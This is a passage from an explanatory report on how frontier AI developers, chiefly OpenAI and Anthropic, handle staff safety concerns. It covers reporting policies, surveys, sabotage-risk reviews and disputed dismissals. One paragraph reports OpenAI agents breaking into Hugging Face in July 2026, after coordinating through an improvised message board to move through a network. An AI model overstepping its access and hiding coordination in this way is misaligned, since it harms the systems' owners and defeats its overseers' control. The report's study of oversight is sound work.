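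The forum members found a flaw in the formal reporting route. Staff who did not trust the Responsible Scaling Officer could report to the board, but Daniela Amodei was then the director who handled such reports, so a complaint about the chief executive would have gone to his sister. An Anthropic employee in the discussion thought this would be fine in practice but accepted that it might be uncomfortable, and offered to suggest adding another director. Informal discussion worked well in this small case, although raising the problem was easier for the forum members because they didn't work at Anthropic.

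This is one person's account, and someone willing to discuss their employer's reporting system in public is probably more comfortable than most colleagues in the company's chat channels. The account also describes Anthropic when it was smaller than in 2026.

### Whom conversation leaves out

Informal discussion works best for people who are present, respected and cleared to know about the project. A contractor who grades a model's answers may be the first to see a problem but not be invited to the launch meeting. A colleague might spend an afternoon on a famous researcher's hunch but only briefly acknowledge the same hunch from a new employee. An employee without clearance may not know that the discussion is taking place, even at a company as informal as French-Owen described OpenAI to be.

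Conversation also leaves a poor record. A chat message is at least written down, unlike a remark in a corridor, but nobody has to reply to it. OpenAI's compliance team tracks the concerns that people bring to it, but OpenAI's policy doesn't assign anyone to track questions in a chat channel. If an engineer posts a worry and gets no answer, her managers could honestly say six months later that nobody reported a problem, while she could just as honestly say that she told everyone.

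People with plenty of context can also misjudge what they see, as OpenAI staff did before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An OpenAI team noticed as early as May that agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand how significant this was, according to *Update* (2026) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents that were using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

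A shared log of odd behaviour might have helped here, if the responders in June could have used it to look up what the team had seen in May. Two observations that seem minor separately can be alarming together, and a conversation connects them only if the right people happen to be in it. A better hotline would probably not have helped, because people don't report things that don't worry them.

### The cost of making concerns formal

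The developers could reply that more formality would make things worse. The company in the earlier example has 2,000 concerns a month. If it gave each one a five-hour formal review, the reviews would occupy more than 60 people full time. Many of them would have to be the experts who run the safety tests, so the company would test its models less.

Formal reporting could also discourage staff from raising concerns early. It is easy to start a conversation with "This may be nothing, but", and harder if the remark opens a case with a colleague's name on it. Staff might then wait until they were certain, by which time the company could have released the model.

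The workload is a good reason not to make every concern formal, but a developer could still have a formal route for those that conversation fails to settle. If discussion resolved 95% of the 2,000 concerns, three people could review the remaining 100. Those 100 may be disproportionately important because, if Argyris was right, they will include most of the concerns that embarrass somebody.

The argument that formality discourages people is weaker. In Edmondson's hospital units, blame rather than paperwork seems to have kept nurses quiet. An AI company could log a concern without naming a culprit, and let the person who raised it decide when to close the entry.

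### Evidence from delayed launches

The best evidence for the developers' view would be a dated message in which an employee objected to a launch, a record that the people in charge considered the objection, and a resulting change to the launch. A company would also need to disclose how many objections changed nothing, since any large organisation can find one success to publicise. Outsiders probably underestimate how often discussion works, because flaws that employees raise and fix quickly rarely make the news.

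There is good evidence that safety concerns have delayed launches at OpenAI, but the evidence is about the board. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, in which he said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information before a final review had led to delays on many other occasions. Kolter said that the company had not pushed back.

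This counts against the most cynical view of OpenAI, that no safety concern ever delays a product. It is weaker evidence on whether everyday discussion works, because the committee was using its formal authority over releases. An employee's worry that reached the committee through ordinary conversation and prompted one of the two requests would be close to the evidence the developers need. But if the committee found the problems by reading the reports it receives for every launch, formal review would deserve the credit. Not For Private Gain has called on OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its powers. OpenAI could probably say whether an employee prompted either request without revealing anything useful to rivals.

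## What the written reporting policies guarantee

When discussion fails to settle a safety concern, the person who raised it has to rely on her company's written promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for handling such reports. Each company promises to do something with a report, but neither promises to reach a decision before releasing the model in question.

A hypothetical case helps show how the rules work. An engineer learns that her company will release a new model in ten days. The company's safety framework calls for a test of whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A colleague ran the test on an early version, but nobody has run it on the release version. She asks about this in the launch channel, and the launch manager replies that the earlier result was fine. She still thinks somebody should test the release version.

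### Which rules are in force

OpenAI's rules are in its 13-page Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026, which replaced a three-page version from October 2024. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its main commitments, and a separate reporting policy sets out how staff can report violations of them.

Anthropic published the reporting policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed it but pointed out that it does not cover other kinds of misconduct, which Anthropic handles under unpublished policies. OpenAI therefore remained the only frontier developer with a public general reporting policy. Anthropic gave its staff a revised version of its policy in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's page (2026), updated on 2 December, still links to it.

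The rules that Anthropic's staff are supposed to enforce have changed more often. The company issued five versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An employee who suspects a breach has to work out which version applied at the time, although Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show most of the changes.

### The skipped test at OpenAI

The engineer can write to OpenAI's Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Compliance manages the hotline, so reports made either way go to the same people. OpenAI says it cannot access the data that would identify an anonymous caller, and Compliance can ask her questions through the line without learning her name. Her colleagues may still guess who made the report, since she has already asked about the test in the launch channel.

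The next step depends on how Compliance classifies the report. OpenAI's published policy (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns, and a skipped test could be either. Misconduct includes intentional violations of OpenAI's policies on testing AI safely, but the policy also lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as its first example of an AI safety concern. The skipped test looks like misconduct if the launch manager knew the framework required a fresh test and decided to do without one, and like a safety concern if he forgot or believed the old result would do.

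The engineer can't tell which it was, because that depends on what the manager was thinking. An investigator could interview him and read his messages, but OpenAI promises an investigation only for misconduct. Compliance may therefore have to classify the report before anyone has gathered the facts that would settle the classification. (Breaking the law counts as misconduct even when nobody meant to, so California's law on frontier models might bring some accidental omissions back into that category.)

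By contrast, the 2024 policy listed violations of company policy on safe testing alongside fraud and sexual harassment, and did not limit them to intentional violations (OpenAI, 2024). The revision lets staff raise dangers that break no rule, which is a considerable improvement for anyone worried about an unforeseen risk. But it also moved accidental breaches of OpenAI's own safety rules into a category that gets no investigation. It is hard to say how much staff lost, because AIWI found the 2024 policy unclear about what would trigger an independent investigation.

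If Compliance treats the skipped test as misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the engineer's report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or the lawyers who work with Security. After gathering the facts, the investigator discusses the findings with departments such as HR and reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". The engineer should get an update within 30 days of reporting, barring extenuating circumstances. OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough.

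If Compliance treats a report as a safety concern, it reviews the report with subject-matter experts. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". The reviewers ask whether the right people made the decision and whether they had enough information. If so, Compliance can conclude that it was a business or policy decision and close the case. Otherwise, Compliance can take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

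This procedure would have been useful before the Challenger launch, when the officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers objected. If OpenAI's leaders wrongly believe that somebody has tested the release version, the review should correct that mistake. It helps much less if they know about the gap and have accepted it, because the reviewers don't have to decide whether accepting it was wise. The engineer's best argument would be that nobody can have enough information about a model's dangers without running the test designed to measure them. This argument is strong here, but it would be weaker if her colleagues had run the test and she only thought it was too easy.

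OpenAI's two-day and 30-day targets also appear in its instructions for misconduct, with no equivalent for safety concerns. Compliance says it will tell the engineer when the review ends, but it will share the outcome only "to the extent appropriate". She might hear nothing until after the launch, and then learn only that the review is over. Staff who get replies like that may decide that reporting is pointless, even if OpenAI fixed the problem.

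### The protection OpenAI offers the reporter

OpenAI's policy protects employees who report a concern in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. To meet that standard, an engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the matter needs more attention. This matters for safety concerns because even well-informed staff will often be mistaken about an unfamiliar risk. The ban on retaliation also covers subtle forms, such as isolating someone who spoke up.

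However, the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If the engineer gets a poor review three months later, her manager will presumably call it honest feedback, and the policy has no rule on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI says it may contact people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether they have suffered retaliation, but it lists this follow-up for complaints such as harassment and discrimination. Because a safety review is not an investigation, the engineer might never be contacted.

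She also has to be careful about keeping evidence, because OpenAI counts taking documents outside its computer systems as theft unless the law protects it. If she emails herself a copy of the launch plan as evidence for her report, she may have committed misconduct. The rule makes sense as a defence against theft, but it may leave the company with the only copy of the evidence. She would need a lawyer to tell her what she can keep.

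In EU countries where it has at least 50 employees, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised personnel without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. Elsewhere, it promises to share names only with a limited number of people who need to know. An engineer in San Francisco therefore has no written right to refuse if Compliance decides that the launch manager's boss needs to know who complained.

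### The same test at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the engineer would first have to work out whether skipping the test broke the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every launch, but it promises an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. If the new model meets that description, the engineer can argue that an analysis without the test is inadequate.

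If it doesn't, skipping the test may only depart from the safety practices in Anthropic's last risk report. The policy allows such departures if the company tracks the noteworthy ones and discloses them, generally in a later report. Anthropic could then reasonably tell her that no breach had occurred. The test might still be required under Anthropic's separate framework for complying with the law, but the company wrote its published reporting policy for its voluntary framework.

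Staff once had clearer rules to work with. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic had to repeat its evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. Staff could have identified and reported that breach just by checking the dates. Anthropic changed the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed and lower-quality tests. It may have been right, and a late test isn't necessarily dangerous. But as a framework comes to depend more on executives' judgement, fewer of their decisions will be clear breaches, and a channel for reporting breaches becomes less useful.

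Since February 2026, an employee who isn't sure whether something is a breach has been able to make an informal inquiry. This would suit the engineer, who may just want to know whether the test was compulsory. It also partly answers the developers' objection that formality stops people from raising concerns early. But an informal inquiry does not trigger an investigation. If the person who answers her is mistaken, or wants the launch to go ahead, the matter could end there unless she files a report.

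An employee can file a report under her own name or anonymously, through a platform run by an outside company, NAVEX. An Anthropic employee who looked up the procedure in 2024 said the link also worked from a personal device and that the platform gave reporters a password so they could exchange messages later.

Anthropic instructs staff to leave protected technical details out of their reports. The engineer can do this easily, since she only has to name the test and the version of the model. A colleague who thinks a new training method has made a test unreliable would have more trouble, because the problem is hard to explain without describing the method. That report would need a follow-up conversation with somebody cleared to know about it.

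By default, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's cofounders. The officer's duties include approving relevant launches, interpreting the policy, and handling reports that someone has broken it. He could therefore approve the launch without the test, receive the engineer's complaint, and then decide whether the policy required the test.

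Anthropic has tried to deal with this by letting staff choose another recipient, and at least one of the options must be an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Under the December version, according to AIWI, such complaints went to Anthropic's president, who is the chief executive's sister. The current wording does not require the board member to be independent, so an executive with a seat on the board would qualify. It is also unclear whether the engineer's report would count as a complaint about the officer's conduct if the officer approved the launch without knowing that the test was missing.

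Anthropic has stronger obligations once it receives a formal report than OpenAI has for safety concerns. It must investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report is substantiated, and document the report and the findings. Anthropic updates its board every quarter on all such reports, including those it found groundless, and must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

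Including the groundless reports is a sensible precaution, since an executive could otherwise keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it. The board may still see only a one-line summary, because the policy doesn't specify how much detail an update must contain.

The Responsible Scaling Policy now also includes Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Breaking that promise would breach the policy, so an employee given such an agreement could report it just as they could report a skipped test.

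### How the terms compare

The table sets out the terms for each kind of report. Anthropic's column covers only what is in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| | Misconduct at OpenAI | AI safety concern at OpenAI | Breach of Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the Integrity Line | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a director if the officer's conduct is at issue |
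| What the company does | Investigates credible allegations | Reviews the matter with experts | Investigates and documents its findings |
| First reply | Within two business days, as a target | No deadline | No deadline |
| Later news for the reporter | An update within 30 days, with exceptions | Notice that the review has ended | No commitment |
| When the board hears | At the company's discretion | If the company escalates the concern | Every quarter, or promptly if serious and substantiated |
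| Appeal against the outcome | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Anthropic offers better terms to an employee who reports a clear breach of a safety rule. She can expect her report to be investigated and mentioned to the board. For a danger that breaks no rule, she is better off at OpenAI, which accepts concerns about any risk of harm from its technology. This matters because the most alarming discovery about a new model may well be one that no framework anticipated. Anthropic may have good internal rules for such cases, but it has not published them.

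None of the deadlines would help the engineer much with a launch ten days away. If she reported on the first day and OpenAI treated the matter as misconduct, her 30-day update could arrive 20 days after the launch. At Anthropic, a report that just missed one quarterly update might take about three months to reach the board, unless the company had substantiated it and judged the risk material. Either company could solve much of this with a short rule requiring any report of a missing pre-launch test to reach the people approving the launch before they decide. The rule would let them go ahead with the launch but prevent them from later claiming they hadn't known about the report.

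### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). A month earlier, AIWI had acknowledged that some developers might have published parts of their policies. An outsider therefore can't check how any of these three companies' policies would handle the skipped test.

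xAI does say that it has a policy. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a survey asking developers whether they had a whistleblowing policy for staff who work on frontier AI, and whether the public could read it. xAI answered that it had a private policy. Asked to explain why it was private, the company wrote that it applied only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy also applies only to the people who work for it, and OpenAI published it anyway.

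xAI gave the same answer about privacy in the November edition from the Future of Life Institute (2025). So did Anthropic, which published its partial policy the following month. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer in either edition. Since the survey had a separate option for companies with no policy, Z.ai's refusal doesn't show that it lacks one.

The survey is useful for finding out what exists, but the companies supplied the answers themselves, and these give little information about quality. The institute's scores are similarly limited, because a zero like the ones it gave Meta and xAI for contract protections could mean that a company has no rule or that it has a good rule which only its staff can see. The score is still a fair measure of what a job applicant can rely on, because she can't see the rule either.

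US law requires listed companies, including Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, to give staff a confidential, anonymous way to raise accounting concerns with the board's audit committee. Unless their private policies go further, an engineer at either company has a clearer route to the board for reporting suspicious accounts than for reporting a skipped safety test.

### How OpenAI's revision scored

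AIWI's assessment of OpenAI is the most detailed outside review of a developer's reporting policy. With help from lawyers, academics and whistleblowing specialists, AIWI compared the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy with Transparency International's best-practice principles and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the group behind the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, and Ashley Gjøvik, a former Apple employee who faced retaliation after raising concerns there.

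AIWI sent OpenAI its findings and later checked the new policy against them. In a preliminary assessment, it found that OpenAI had "significantly or partially addressed" eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when the findings arrived, so AIWI can't take credit for all of the changes.

The three critical improvements offer less to someone with an AI safety concern than a reader might expect from a score of eight out of 13. AIWI says that giving Compliance a central role only partly answers its worry about the influence of company lawyers, and that the new category for AI safety concerns partly fixes confusion about what the policy covers. The third improvement sets dates for replying to people who file reports. AIWI presents this as an answer to its complaint about long silences, but the dates apply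 to reports of misconduct, not to AI safety concerns.

AIWI also notes that OpenAI still does not offer an appeal or a direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. OpenAI also does not commit to monitoring how well the system works or reporting on it regularly to the board or staff. AIWI says the policy also omits several specific steps under California law, but acknowledges that OpenAI may take them in practice.

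Anthropic has promised to verify compliance with its reporting policy through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". AIWI described this promise as a first for a frontier developer. Anthropic has not said what it will measure, so the promise will be easier to judge once the company publishes results.

More basically, a company's promise may not give employees a legal right. Most American employees work "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. AIWI warns that standard at-will terms usually preserve management's discretion regardless of internal policy. If OpenAI broke its promise not to retaliate, the engineer might have a claim under a whistleblower statute but none under the policy. OpenAI could also try to keep internal discussions of her report out of court by claiming they were confidential legal advice. Anthropic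 describes internal reports of breaches as legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI had not yet established which law the company meant.

These criticisms should not make OpenAI look worse than companies that have published nothing. AIWI makes the same point and thinks the unpublished policies are unlikely to be stronger, which is a reasonable guess. Publishing a policy exposes its gaps, and if critics punished companies for that, other companies would have less reason to publish theirs.

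### Who employs the person who decides

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, company employees are the first to judge a report. NAVEX provides Anthropic's anonymous reporting platform, but Anthropic executives handle the reports. At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a safety concern goes any further, and OpenAI doesn't disclose in its policy whom Compliance answers to. AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance was of Legal, HR and the executives.

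OpenAI's misconduct procedure includes a check for conflicts of interest. Its written procedure for safety concerns has no such check, although conflicts may be more likely there. The developers argue that judging a safety concern takes a lot of context, and the experts with the most context on the engineer's skipped test may be the colleagues who planned the launch. AIWI noted that the policy does not specify whether the subject-matter experts are insiders.

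This arrangement also makes OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, less useful as a second route. The line may still help by attracting people who would be too frightened to give their names. But if Compliance wrongly closes a report, resubmitting it through the line won't help, because Compliance reads those reports too.

Employees can be good judges of their own company's decisions. Company accountants often find errors in company accounts, and an insider could see in an afternoon what an outsider might take weeks to understand. Whether the reviewer is an employee matters less than whether the executive whose decision is under review can affect the reviewer's pay, promotion or job. Anthropic's rule about recipients addresses this by guaranteeing an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That executive may still report to the chief executive, who approves risk reports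 together with the officer, and the Responsible Scaling Policy has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive.

Directors are better placed to be independent, provided they don't also run the company. At OpenAI, however, they hear about a safety concern only if somebody below them decides to escalate it. Anthropic tells its directors about every formal report, but those reports concern Anthropic's own conduct. To find out whether managers had wrongly dismissed a complaint, a director would need an investigator who works for her.

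### The internal audit proposal

In 2023, Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work, should set up an internal audit function, a team that continually assesses how well the company manages risk. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Schuett suggested that it could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

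Such a team would be particularly good at catching the engineer's problem. An auditor could compare the tests that the framework requires with the tests that staff ran on the release version and find the gap, so nobody would have to risk a career by reporting it.

Auditors could also check how the company handles reports. Suppose that Compliance closes 90 safety concerns in a year and should have escalated nine of them. If auditors reread ten of the 90, chosen at random, they would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the nine. They would still have to recognise the mistake, but even a modest check might make Compliance more careful about closing cases.

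Schuett acknowledged that an audit team costs money, slows people down and depends on the quality of its members, and that there is little empirical evidence that internal audit delivers the benefits he described. The team would also help less with concerns that are harder to assess than the engineer's. An auditor can easily see that a test is missing, but may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a test that staff did run was too easy. Unless the board gave the team clearance for restricted projects, it could audit only the less sensitive work.

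Neither OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for a team of this kind. OpenAI's board has an Audit Committee, but the policy mentions it only as a body that the company may notify about serious allegations.

Anthropic comes closer, because it promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy and about once a year commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed the main procedures. That organisation could discover that Anthropic had failed to send the board a quarterly update. But the review covers only procedure, so Anthropic could still pass if it had promptly investigated and documented the engineer's report but wrongly concluded that the test didn't matter.

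## Whether staff use the channels and are safe when they do

Outsiders do not know how often staff at frontier developers use the reporting channels. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), all nine companies scored zero out of ten for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, though some may keep good figures privately. Companies in other industries often publish such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

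The evidence about AI developers consists of one answer that Anthropic gave an evaluator, a few surveys, and the public accounts of people who lost their jobs or resigned.

### Anthropic's answer to METR

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, which reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the report or the documents behind it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

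This is the closest thing to a usage figure from any frontier developer, but it covers very little. It excludes, for example, breaches involving biological weapons and concerns that researchers raised with their team leaders instead of reporting formally. It also relies on the company's own account. METR did arrange interviews to check Anthropic's answers to a separate list of technical questions. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

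The same review describes a mistake that came to light outside the internal reporting channels. Anthropic at first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning look more harmless than it is. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Some employees may have known this already, or perhaps nobody had put the facts together. Even those who knew may have had no reason to file a formal report, because an error in a draft is not obviously a breach of policy. The absence of reports was therefore not a reliable sign that the draft was sound.

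### What a low count could mean

A low number of reports can mean that there are few problems or that staff discuss them well informally. It can also mean that staff are afraid to report, think reporting is futile or don't know about the channel. Other evidence, unlike the number of reports, would differ between these cases.

| Reason for few reports | What an anonymous staff survey would find | What a review of past incidents would find |
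|---|---|---|
| Few problems | Staff know the channel and would use it | Few incidents, which nobody could have spotted early |
| Good informal discussion | Staff know the channel but seldom need it | Colleagues had raised the problem and somebody had acted |
| Fear or futility | Staff know the channel and avoid it | Somebody had noticed and kept quiet |
| Ignorance of the channel | Staff cannot say how to report | Somebody had noticed but did not know whom to tell |

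The share of reports that are anonymous is also useful, especially over time. Suppose a company received ten reports last year, seven of them anonymous, and 30 this year, nine of them anonymous. Named reports rose from three to 21, which suggests that staff have become less afraid, so the higher total may not mean that the company has become more dangerous. In a single year the share is harder to interpret, because a high figure could mean either that people fear being identified or that they trust the company's promise of anonymity.

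A company could also track how many of the people who reported later leave. Suppose 20 employees reported under their own names and six of them left within a year, at a company where 10% of staff leave annually. That would be three times the expected number, and chance alone would produce six or more departures only about 1% of the time. This wouldn't prove retaliation, because some of the six may have been unhappy before they reported, but the board ought to ask why they left.

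AIWI says companies should publish these measures, along with appeal rates and reporters' satisfaction. The developers could fairly object that, with three reports in a year, a detailed breakdown might reveal who made them. They could avoid this by publishing combined totals for several years, or by giving the details only to the board and an auditor.

### What staff say in surveys

No published survey of a frontier developer's staff gives both its sample size and its recruitment method. Many insiders interviewed by AIWI did not know or understand their company's reporting system, but AIWI gives neither detail for these interviews. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* mentions that AIWI began its research in 2024 by consulting more than 100 people, but these included governance researchers as well as insiders, so the number is not a sample size for employees.

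AIWI and Coventry University are running a better survey, an anonymous questionnaire for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover how staff could raise concerns, what stops them, and how their companies evaluate the concerns they raise. To keep out impostors, the survey includes trivial questions that only employees of these companies should be able to answer. AIWI has promised a report but has not published results.

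The survey will probably have trouble reaching the people whose answers matter most. AIWI promises respondents that it collects no metadata, but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect fake responses. There may be an innocent explanation, but a frightened employee who reads the small print might decide not to respond. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. This should make people more willing to answer, but readers may not be able to tell from the results whether staff at one developer are more afraid than staff at another.

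*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which 82% of AI workers stay quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they fear for their reputations. "AI workers" is a far wider group than the staff of frontier developers, and people who say nothing in a meeting may still speak to their manager afterwards. The reason they gave is believable, though, because the business students studied by Milliken and colleagues also worried more about how others would see them than about losing their jobs.

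The Future of Life Institute has proposed that in company surveys, at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could meet this standard even if fewer than 70% of all its staff agree. Suppose 400 of its 2,000 employees answer the survey and 80% of them agree. If only half of the other 1,600 would have agreed, the figure for all staff is 56%. Employees who distrust the company are probably the least likely to answer a survey that it runs, so the response rate matters as much as the result.

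*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests further reasons why staff might censor their answers, including that everybody gains when a model launches or the company's value rises. An employee who reports a problem may be putting her colleagues' money at risk as well as her own. The paper recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews that staff have good reason to believe are anonymous. METR's single interview could hardly be anonymous.

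### Two figures from securities cases

Because there is so little data from AI companies, campaigners use figures from finance. AIWI cites two figures from cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first raised the matter inside their company, and 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had done so. The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit led by the lawyer Stephen Kohn, urged insiders to be very careful about internal channels because of the 95% figure.

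The figure does not show that reporting internally is riskier than going straight to a regulator, though Kohn may still be right to urge caution. Comparing the risks also requires knowing how many people used each route without suffering retaliation. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 100 suffer retaliation, of whom 95 reported internally first and five went directly outside. The table shows how the risk of each route would vary with the number of people who reported internally. All the figures are hypothetical except the 95% share.

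| People who reported internally first, out of 1,000 | Retaliation among them | Retaliation among those who went directly outside |
|---|---|---|
| 970 | 95 of 970 (9.8%) | 5 of 30 (16.7%) |
| 950 | 95 of 950 (10.0%) | 5 of 50 (10.0%) |
| 750 | 95 of 750 (12.7%) | 5 of 250 (2.0%) |

Nearly all the victims reported internally first, but the internal route is still the safer one if more than 95% of all people who report do the same. If fewer do, it is the more dangerous route, and at 75% it is more than six times as dangerous.

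The 75% is a poor substitute for the missing number, so it does not justify choosing the bottom row. According to AIWI, it describes people who received an award from the SEC, a small and unusual group. An employee whose manager listens and fixes the problem has no reason to contact the SEC, so she appears in neither figure, while anyone who suffers retaliation has an extra reason to contact it. Both effects make internal reporting look worse in the SEC's files than it is across everyone who tries it. Reporting internally can also mean just telling one's boss, which nearly everybody does first.

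There is still a good argument for Kohn's advice, even without the 95% figure. An employer cannot easily punish somebody for a complaint it doesn't know about, and a confidential report to a regulator may stay secret for months. The argument is weaker at an AI company, where only a few people may know enough to have made the complaint.

### What the public record contains

The Future of Life Institute also compiles each developer's history of whistleblowing and retaliation. In its Winter 2025 edition, the institute found no publicly reported incidents at Anthropic or OpenAI since that summer. The July 2026 edition, which used evidence up to 3 June, added a disputed dismissal at OpenAI and repeated the earlier finding for Anthropic. Meta's entry is mostly about Sarah Wynn-Williams, and xAI's is about staff who leaked details of a project in which the company asked more than 200 employees to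 film their faces to train its Grok model.

Many of the entries have nothing to do with the safety of AI models. A former Google Cloud director says his supervisor blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor for misconduct, including being drunk at work. A Google sales employee in Britain said the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager who boasted to clients about his sex life. Google denied this, and a judge dismissed all three of her claims. Such cases are weak evidence of how Google treats a researcher who questions a safety test, although that researcher may well have heard about them.

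The institute found no cases of any kind at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but this doesn't show that their staff are safer than those at other companies. An incident is recorded only if somebody goes public and a journalist or court takes it up, so a company where everyone is too frightened to talk would also have no recorded cases. AIWI's own collection, with six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other big technology companies, shows what can happen to people but not how often it does.

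Studies of famous cases have the same limitation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43–57% of them, and four of the 30 received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously, and the whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent outside bodies over time. These findings come from public information, which seldom includes people who report a problem quietly, get it fixed and keep their jobs. Among all whistleblowers, the rate of harm is probably lower and the share of anonymous reports probably higher.

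### The disputed dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Two months later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its models and methods. He said he shared the memo with some of the directors after a serious security incident, and HR then gave him a formal warning. The company later accused him of a leak because he had sent three outside researchers a document of ideas about preparing for advanced AI. By his account, he had removed the sensitive parts and was following normal practice at OpenAI. He also said the company told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

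An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with how he described its security. If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI punished him partly for taking a concern to its own board, and his case would be the most direct public evidence from a frontier developer that internal reporting is unsafe. Both sides agree that he sent the document. OpenAI could strengthen its case by showing that it had dismissed other people for sharing similar material even though they had not previously upset anyone at the company.

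In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say she was fired within weeks of objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who are campaigning for a stronger law, acknowledge that hardly anybody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

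The timing is weaker evidence than it appears, because a safety executive's job includes objecting to launches. If she objects every month, her dismissal will come within weeks of an objection whatever the reason for it. The timing would be stronger evidence if she had rarely objected before, or if nobody had acted on the complaint against her until she objected.

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 is different because the dispute is about what they told an outside organisation. They warned afterwards that the dismissal could discourage staff from raising concerns and from working with independent experts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026). Karl Koch of AIWI and a former insider at a frontier developer treated the case as proof that AI companies cannot police themselves (Koch, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*,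 2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman by the end of the month, asking him to protect whistleblowers. These reactions do not establish whether the material the three researchers shared was confidential.

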